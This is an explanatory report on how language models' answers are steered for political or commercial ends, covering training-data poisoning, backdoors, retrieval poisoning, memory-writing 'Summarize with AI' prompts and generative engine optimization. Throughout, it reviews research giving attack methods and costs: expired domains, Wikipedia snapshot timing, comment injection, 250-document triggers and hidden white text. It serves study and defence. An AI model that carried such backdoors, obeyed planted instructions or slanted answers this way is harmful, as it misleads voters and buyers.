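# Data poisoning and other ways to slant language models for political or commercial ends

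## Who can steer a language model's answers, and at which points

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on LLMs, and people now ask them about candidates, products and laws. Political parties, activists, companies and governments have an interest in the answers, and some try to change them. Steering means deliberately changing what a model tells its users, by any route. One route is data poisoning, which means placing content in a model's training data to change how the model behaves, but other routes cost less.

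Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature in 2026, used one of the cheapest ways to steer a chatbot's answers. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer page about himself to his campaign website, the chatbot recommended him instead, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

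### How an answer comes about

Lloyd changed a page that the chatbot could read while answering, without having access to the model itself. Such pages are one of five points where somebody can steer a model's answers.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web, and the model learns to predict what comes next in it. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may call for 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is more than any staff could read. An outsider can therefore plant text without access to the developer, by writing somewhere that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) will visit, such as a blog, a Wikipedia article or a comment section. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining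 Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assume an attacker who has the powers of an ordinary web user and does not know which pages the developer will collect. The effects of poisoned text can last as long as the model does, and removing them may require retraining from scratch. The developer is best placed to find such text, though NIST warns that this may be very difficult in a large corpus. Others can hardly check, because developers do not usually share full details of their training text (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*).

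Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers or compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they write or prefer. An outsider can interfere by becoming one of the people who supply the examples or ratings. This is plausible because developers sometimes draw on large numbers of participants, and NIST lists both kinds of data as open to poisoning. A company that builds on another firm's model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. A slant introduced in post-training lasts until someone retrains the model. The developer's testers are the most likely to catch it, if they happen to test the affected subject.

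The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message. NIST gives the example of an instruction that the model is a helpful financial assistant. Anyone allowed to edit this text can change the answers that every user of the product gets, starting with the next conversation, and can reverse the change just as quickly. Users do not normally see the prompt, but they may suspect an edit if answers shift suddenly. They may also get the model to reveal its instructions, which NIST classes as an attack on the operator.

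The earliest chatbots answered from training alone, which left them out of date on news. Current ones use retrieval, which means they search the web or a database for documents that match the question, add them to the prompt and write the answer from them. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore influence the answer if the search picks that page. The Straits Times reported that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes in a finding by Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots describe candidates.

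How long such an effect lasts depends as much on the search system as on the page. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, by Washington Post reporters Duncan and Schaul (2026), found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, one man's AI-compiled voter guide, in 22% of its answers to election questions. After the reporters shared this with OpenAI, the figure fell to 4%. In the second round of tests, Anthropic's Claude began linking to the site frequently, so a correction at one company did not help another's users. Outsiders could measure this because chatbots often name the pages they draw on. The reporters also described a publisher changing answers by accident. Faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference, had been blocking ChatGPT.

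The last point is stored memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to write to these notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. A planted note affects one user and persists until that user deletes it. Users can usually see the note on the settings page if they look there. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and reports that success varied between assistants and that some of the behaviours no longer worked in later tests.

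### Who has which access

NIST sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, the documents a model reads at run time, the queries it receives, or the model itself. The companies behind the summary buttons control a query that the user sends by clicking.

This scheme suits security engineering better than the study of political and commercial influence. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives. A developer that deliberately slants its own model does not meet that definition, because the slant is the objective. Sadeddine and colleagues, however, count the developer among the possible manipulators and note that it could select training text to favour an opinion. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. They also distinguish the firm that develops a model from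 "downstream providers", which offer another firm's model to their own customers and write their own system prompts.

Consultants sell election campaigns generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that chatbots cite or recommend it. Fees run from hundreds of dollars a month for a small monitoring job to tens of thousands when they include consulting and paid media, according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Prices are harder to find for the other actors, so their costs below are mostly rough judgements based on the kind of work involved.

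| Actor | Access | Aim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party or candidate | Its own website; Wikipedia and Reddit; paid placements on sites that chatbots cite | A favourable description, or the recommendation itself | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month |
| Activist group | The same public pages, with volunteers to write and post | Its own account of a cause or a bill | Mostly people's time |
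| Seller | Its own website; forums; buttons that write to user memory | First place in a product recommendation | As little as installing a plugin, according to Microsoft |
| Foreign state | Many websites in many languages; automated comments; pressure on developers under its jurisdiction | Its version of events in the answers, or unreliable answers on a subject | Hosting and machine-written text, so low per page |
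| Model developer | Every stage | Legal compliance, product policy, or the owner's opinions | From one edited sentence to a new training run |
| Operator that builds on another firm's model | System prompt; the documents the model searches; sometimes fine-tuning | Promotion of its own goods, or silence on awkward subjects | A few lines of instructions; more for fine-tuning |

An outsider with no direct access to a model can partly make up for it by posting a large volume of text online. Graf and colleagues calculate that an outsider who wanted 250 planted documents in a training set, a number that earlier research found sufficient for some attacks, would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated commenting could reach that scale, but a developer or an operator can slant the model more dependably by writing instructions for it.

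Insiders also leave fewer public traces. Reporters and researchers can count web pages, forum posts and share buttons, but they usually can't see a line in a system prompt or a choice of training examples. Documented cases will therefore over-represent outsiders, and a shortage of cases involving, for example, a bank's customer-service chatbot is weak evidence that operators behave well.

### Poisoning and placement

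Press reports often use "poisoning" for anything that makes a chatbot repeat planted material. Specialists are not much stricter. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, limit the word to attacks on training or fine-tuning, and complain that researchers use it inconsistently even within those limits. Some use it only for altering the data that a victim will train on, while others also use it for giving the victim a model that the attacker has already corrupted, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, lists "training data poisoning" and "RAG poisoning" separately (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents). Microsoft's "AI Recommendation Poisoning" concerns stored memory and involves no training.

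The narrow sense of "data poisoning" is worth keeping because influence through training and influence through retrieval differ in speed, duration and remedy. A page placed for retrieval can work within minutes and stops working when the search no longer returns it. Poisoned training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, which may never happen, and deleting the text afterwards does not undo its effect on that model. OpenAI runs separate crawlers, GPTBot for pages that may go into training and OAI-SearchBot for pages used in ChatGPT's search, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. OpenAI's search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in those permissions.

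If a site allows both OpenAI's search crawler and its training crawler, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so a page written to appear in this week's answers can also end up in a later model's training data. A planted claim in a chatbot's answer could therefore have come from search or from training. A researcher can ask again with search switched off. Training is the more likely source if the chatbot repeats the claim, and search is more likely if it doesn't.

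Retrieved pages can also contain instructions. NIST explains that models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can follow instructions it finds on a web page. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. Lloyd's page gave the chatbot something to report but no instructions.

### Steering, unintended bias and ordinary persuasion

A language model can give slanted answers without anyone intending it. Sadeddine and colleagues describe how a model can absorb the web's prejudice, conspiracy theories and lopsided coverage in training and repeat them. Retrieval can tilt answers too. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual integrity were set up to be easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones, according to The Straits Times. Some owners of the easier-to-read sites may want chatbots to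 visit, while others may never have put up a barrier.

Labandibar (2026), in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, gives a plausible example from Ohio's 7th congressional district. ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison of the candidates, described the incumbent's committee work and legislation, and then noted that the challenger had no such record. Labandibar volunteers to help candidates become more visible to chatbots, and one partisan's hours with one chatbot do not establish a general bias. But this kind of slant could arise without anyone intending it, because incumbents have longer public records. Repeated questioning can reveal the slant, but showing intent requires other evidence, such as a contract, a pitch to a client or a record of who edited a prompt.

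Intent alone does not make influence objectionable either. Candidates have always written to win votes, and a reader who picks up a leaflet knows who printed it. Four questions help to separate ordinary persuasion from manipulation:

- Is the content false, in a way its author knew or could easily have checked?
- Does it hide who wrote it or paid for it?
- Does it pose as the work of independent sources?
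- Does the author publish at a volume meant for machines, far beyond what any person would read?

A candidate's accurate question-and-answer page meets all four criteria because it is true, carries the campaign's name and is a single page that voters can also read. It may change a chatbot's recommendation, but that doesn't make it objectionable. If the chatbot repeats the campaign's self-description without attribution, the chatbot's design is at fault.

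A hundred sites that pose as independent but hide a common owner are deceptive even if every sentence on them is accurate, because they make one owner's claims look like agreement among many sources. Few people would ever read all hundred. The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known example of such mass publishing.

An unlabeled paid placement is harder to judge. It may be accurate, and there may be only one, but it is still unacceptable because it hides the payment and passes as the host publication's independent work. According to The Jerusalem Post, a consultant's proposal for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts, combined hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots with paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite. If the pages are signed and truthful, they raise only the question of volume, the weakest of the four questions, since a good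 reference work also publishes more than anyone reads. Whether the placements are acceptable depends almost entirely on whether they are labeled and whether the chatbot repeats the label.

These questions are about conduct, but harm can occur without misconduct. The Ballot Brief's founder wanted chatbots to read the site and says he tries to be accurate, yet Duncan and Schaul found many mistakes on it, including a profile that merged two candidates named Robert Garcia.

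### What the evidence has to show

Steering a language model can affect an election or a market only if three steps succeed. Planted content has to get into the training data, the retrieved pages or the memory. It then has to change the model's answers, and those answers have to change what people think or do. People often present proof of one step as proof of all three.

Graf and colleagues studied separately whether planted text gets into training data and whether it changes a model's answers. They simulated planting comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers build training datasets, and estimated that a comment aimed at a random page has about a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. They also trained small models on text of which 0.1% favoured one company over a rival. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, preference for the favoured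 company was 19 percentage points higher than in a clean model after pretraining, but only 2.6 points higher after post-training. So planted content can enter the training data and still have little effect on the finished assistant. Backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, may be harder to remove. NIST cites research in which they survived additional safety training.

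When a model uses retrieval, a citation shows that it retrieved a page, but the answer might have been the same without it. A repeated error is better evidence that the page influenced the answer, because an accurate source would not have supplied the error. For example, The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the mistake to Duncan and Schaul.

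Lloyd's case is also relevant to the second link, but it is a single before-and-after comparison, and chatbots' answers can vary for reasons unrelated to a candidate's website. People who know the field disagree about how much control such edits give. Jordan Haines, whose team at the progressive group Run for Something built the tool that advised Lloyd, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University who studies AI and democracy, told The Straits Times that the process is really difficult to control because LLMs are changing and unpredictable. Haines has a tool to promote, and Noveck's caution fits better with a citation rate that fell from 22% to 4% in one round of retesting. Both could be right about different races, since one new page probably has more influence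 when little else exists about a candidate.

On the third link, the available figures measure exposure to AI answers, not their effect. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million US voters get election information from AI, and the head of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. Those people could have ignored the answer, checked it elsewhere or already made up their minds. Measuring the effect of slanted answers requires experiments that randomly give some people slanted answers and others neutral ones, then compare what they believe and choose.

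## Experiments that plant content in training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an outsider could get content into a training dataset through expired web domains and Wikipedia. Earlier researchers on data poisoning had generally assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and measured the damage.

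Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user has to download the contents separately. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, all of images, and calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and returned an error message each time.

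The Wikipedia vulnerability matters more for language models because nearly all of them train on Wikipedia. The site forbids crawlers on its live pages, so developers use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Articles were copied in a consistent order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when most would be copied to within about half an hour. Using 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an attacker could get a bad edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they checked, 22 were more vulnerable, with the highest estimate at 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker's success rate below these estimates.

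They also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. The only match was a domain squatter serving adverts. The search covered two image datasets, so it is weak evidence about the text used to train language models.

### Slanted answers that survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison models during pretraining and test whether the effects survived post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from the simulated attacker.

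Three of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested were backdoors. When the prompt contained a trigger string, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth attack was belief manipulation, which has no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. "Belief" here means which of two answers a model rates as more probable. The researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with 50 questions for each. The poisoned documents were chats in which the assistant always took the same side, for instance that HP printers are better than Epson's or that California is larger than Texas.

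The researchers held back ten questions per comparison and tested whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted side. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side on both products and facts. The gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors also survived, but the harmful-request backdoor had no measurable effect on safety.

This is the most direct evidence that a preference planted in pretraining can reach a finished assistant, but it took a very large amount of poisoned data. A share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each comparison, all in chats that answer nearly the same question as the test. Zhang and colleagues looked for the minimum amount only with the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. That result does not establish that so little data could change a model's preference between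 printers, let alone between political parties.

They argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model whose code they used, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the total. The argument is much weaker for Dolma 3, a newer open dataset in which Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of those documents. Shares of documents and shares of tokens are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The attacker would also have to vandalise one in fifteen Wikipedia articles within about a day.

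### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a percentage of the training data is the right measure of how much poison an attack needs. That measure makes large models look safe, because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is more than anyone could plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

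The experiment implanted a narrow behaviour, in which a model wrote gibberish when its prompt contained a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then randomly chosen tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

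Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning with a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined success even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned documents rather than a certain percentage of the training data. This doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's politics, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can.

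Competition from other text matters most. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poison, whereas the name of a party or a president appears in a vast number of other documents. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured the effect of such competition. It further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models preferred the false answer for 5–9% of the facts. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The training text contained only these statements, so the exact percentages won't transfer to a real dataset. But if the share of text about a particular fact matters, 250 documents might be enough for an obscure local candidate and would be far too few for a famous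 one. Even that is uncertain, since *Layer of Truth* found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

A political slant also has to be broader than a backdoor that produces gibberish in response to a single cue, because it would have to appear in answers to differently worded questions about taxes, candidates and bills. Tests of false facts give some idea of the extra effort. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to treat a false fact as true typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens, and that implausible facts benefit from more. The number of examples needed also varies between backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes one that makes an AI agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data, and it became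 common only from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' work, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but this backdoor needed several times as many.

Smaller numbers of documents can still have an effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. A hundred documents therefore had most of the effect this method could achieve, but the model still did not believe most of the facts. This was concentrated training on a finished model, whereas in pretraining the documents are scattered among everything else. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact during pretraining consistently helped a model learn it but did not guarantee that it would.

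Post-training is another obstacle, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive it. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Post-training would probably weaken a preference without a trigger more than it would a backdoor, because ordinary example conversations resemble the questions that would bring out the preference but never contain the backdoor's secret phrase.

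### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data. For an outsider who posts comments on web pages, the 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimated is the product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. The probability of capture was 71.9%, the share of planted comments that remained after a standard tool stripped menus and layout from the pages.

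The last probability combines the pass rates of three filters from Dolma 3. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed a set of rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. The filters apply to whole pages, so a planted comment's survival depends mostly on the page that contains it. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate of 7.2%. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

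An attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). The true effort could be much lower, because most of those pages have no comments and a program could skip them. About 4% of comments planted on the remaining pages survive, so some 6,300 successful posts would be enough. The effort could also be much higher, because the 3.4% includes pages where users must register before commenting. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try about 820,000 pages chosen at random. Graf and colleagues also warn that sites may block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not reveal.

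Anyone can pay to put advert text on thousands of sites, but that text does not reach the training data. Common Crawl stores pages without running the scripts that load their adverts. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advert slots in its archive and found no text adverts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do, most slots filled, but the advert was usually inside a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. The little advert text they could extract came from the advertising platform or from stray computer code, not from advertisers.

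Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step separately, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Routine cleaning is therefore most likely to remove the gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents to plant.

### How much brand preference survives

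Graf and colleagues trained models on data containing planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They compared how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The figures below are percentage points above a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

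| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.3 |

Before fine-tuning, model size made hardly any difference to the effect. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining effect was about the same whether the attacker had supplied 0.1% or 0.001% of the text. Either a small effect survives regardless of how much text the attacker supplies, or differences of two or three points are noise. Noise is a real possibility because there were only three pairs of brands and 20 test questions for each.

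The experiment does not explain why larger models lost more. Perhaps they learn more from the same fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning could also hide a preference without erasing it, since it teaches a new conversational format that the planted text did not use. The results for planted text without any question-and-answer labels, the hardest kind to filter, hint at this. At 1.3 billion parameters, the effect of this text was +18.2 points before fine-tuning and −0.3 after.

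The brand results also involve far more planted text than the 190,000-page calculation. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poison rate means about 52 million planted tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about a million surviving comments, which would take attempts on about 800 million pages. Even the 0.001% rate needs about 10,000 surviving comments and 8 million attempts. Larger datasets would require still more planted text if belief manipulation depends on the share of poisoned text, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents, as backdoors seem to. No one has run Souly and colleagues' experiment with a brand preference or a political claim, so the amount of text needed for this kind of attack on a commercial model is largely a guess.

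Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to commercial chatbots. First, its largest model is tiny by current standards and had a short post-training, a stage into which commercial developers put enormous effort. The downward trend in the table suggests that they would remove even more of the effect. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. Their planted text imitated the chat formats of real assistants, which may have helped the preferences last. Second, the 0.13% figure comes from a single public set of filters designed for English text. Commercial developers do not publish their filters, and a developer that deleted all comments would bring the figure to zero.

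### Planting political claims

Printers and aeroplanes are convenient test topics because a model has no strong preference between the brands beforehand. Experiments with political material are newer, and in most of them researchers continue training an existing model, which is cheaper than pretraining a new one.

The experiment closest to a real influence campaign is in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The claim was politically useful because blaming arsonists draws attention away from climate change. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of one model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text,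 then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

Models trained on the false posts stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers. The neutral versions did so in one of 36, and models trained on corrections did so in three. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 repeated the figure of 183, so a fact-checker searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

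In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24. Passages with the inflated count but accurate legal wording never produced it. The models learned the false claim from the wording, which suggests that a campaign could slant a model with text in which every number is correct.

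The effect is large, but the models were also heavily exposed to the planted posts. The posts made up 1.76% of the added training text and appeared at the end of training, with no post-training afterwards. Results also varied between repeated runs, from two to eight false answers out of 12.

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment gives a reason for caution about the measures that Zhang, Graf and their colleagues used. They trained eight models on false capital cities, with 1,000 false statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. But when a fixed rule picked a capital from each model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, it picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Comparing the probabilities of two ready-made sentences is also a direct test, and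 it can exaggerate how far a planted claim spreads into other uses. It can also miss an effect. With 500 statements per country, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, yet the rule picked the wrong capital more often from their yes-or-no answers.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents reporting that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had actually rejected. This was one of five false facts in the study, and how strongly models adopted them depended on the number of documents and the amount of unrelated text mixed in. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text that looks harmless can plant stereotypes about religion, race and class.

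A model's general political leaning, unlike a single false claim, seems to follow the bulk of its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the training datasets of open models contain more left-leaning than right-leaning material. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models, in most cases before any post-training. The correlation doesn't establish that the data caused the leaning, but a later experiment suggests that it did. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's AI company, and had them debate simulated users. The original model and the Wikipedia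 version more often changed position to agree with left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version did so more often with right-wing users, especially those on the radical right.

That experiment changed an entire body of political text, which a developer can do but someone posting comments online cannot. None of these studies planted support for a party or candidate during pretraining and then followed it through post-training to a finished assistant. The claim that an outsider could do so is extrapolated from experiments involving printers and bushfires.

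### Whether larger models are easier to steer

Larger models are no better protected against backdoors than smaller ones, up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues argue that large models are easier targets, because their bigger training datasets offer more places to plant the same 250 documents.

Studies conflict on whether larger models are less affected by planted claims and preferences that need no trigger. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. Tian and Rizoiu saw something similar within one family of models, where false picks rose by 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 1.5 billion and 3.1 at 3 billion. But they rose by 10.3 points in a 9-billion-parameter model from a different family, so design and training can matter more than size. Churina and colleagues found broadly similar shifts from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters,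 with the highest rate in the largest model.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the training text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. They found that larger models were more sensitive to the poison. The experiment did not measure slant, and an attacker who wants to promote a party or a product would prefer the model to perform as well as before.

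The evidence slightly favors the idea that larger models are harder to steer without a trigger, at least after post-training. I would not put much weight on it, because the supporting studies used models of at most 3 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless test content in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check how much of it remains in the finished assistant.

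## Experiments that plant content on web pages chatbots read

Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a training set. An attack on retrieval needs far less planted text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the model that answered from it gave their chosen false answer to 97% of the questions. However, they put their texts straight into the database, whereas someone who publishes a web page first has to get a search engine to return it.

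### From question to cited answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimization and described a typical system, which closely resembled Microsoft's Bing chatbot at the time. One model rewrites the user's question as several simpler searches, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. A second model summarises each page, and a third writes the answer from the summaries and adds citations. Some systems skip the summaries and give the last model the page text. A planted page can drop out at any of these steps.

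Someone who plants a page cannot see how the chatbot rewrites a user's question into searches. If a voter asks who would be best for small businesses in a Missouri primary, the chatbot might search for the candidates' names, the district or the party's economic policy. A campaign page that matches none of those searches has no effect, however well it answers the voter's question.

Next comes ranking. Ordinary search engines reward links from other sites and an established domain, which small publishers find hard to get. Many retrieval systems also compare meanings. They turn the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score how close the two lists are:

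score(question, text) = similarity(embedding of question, embedding of text)

The system keeps the few texts with the highest scores. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true, so a false page that closely matches the question can outscore an accurate one that doesn't. The cutoff can also exclude highly ranked pages. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their model only the top five Google results, partly to save on computing costs, so a page in sixth place could not affect the answer.

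Even when a chatbot's search selects a page, the model may receive only part of it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, note that some chatbots read whole pages and others only the snippets from the search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds that the page's structure, the software that extracts its text and the limit on how much a model can read at once all affect what the model receives. The model can also receive text that no human visitor would notice, such as tiny white letters on a white background.

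The model then has to reconcile the pages with one another and with what it learned in training. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) separated these influences using manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each. The researchers swapped the brand names between pages, so that praise for one tablet was now attached to another, and asked several models for recommendations. Every model tended to favour products whose pages came earlier in its input. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations depended largely on the brand name and little on what the page said, so a little-known seller or candidate starts at a disadvantage that a better page may not overcome.

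Citation is the last step and an unreliable guide to the others, because a chatbot can also follow a page that it never mentions.

None of these steps changes the model, so a new page can affect a chatbot's answers without the filtering, training run, post-training and product release that must happen before text planted for training can do so.

### Being found and being believed

According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text has to meet two conditions. The search component has to select it, and it has to lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeated the question would be easy to find but would contain no answer. The researchers therefore joined two passages, one that resembled the question and one that supported the false answer.

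The 97% figure comes from a version of the attack in which the attacker could neither inspect nor query the search component or the model. Five rival attacks all stayed below 70%. Two defences, paraphrasing and a filter for statistically unusual text, did not stop the original attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needed only one planted text per question.

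These results apply better to a company's internal document store than to the open web. The database had no equivalent of a site's reputation, so the system treated a planted text the same as a passage from Wikipedia. If a system reads five texts per question, five planted ones can also displace all the others. Each question had one specific target answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, which is easier to change than an assessment of a candidate's record.

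### Rewriting a page

Most of what firms sell as GEO is ordinary editing. Aggarwal and colleagues tested such edits on 1,000 questions. For each question, they took the top five Google results, picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer from all five. They measured the rewritten page's visibility as its share of the answer's cited words, with extra weight for words near the top.

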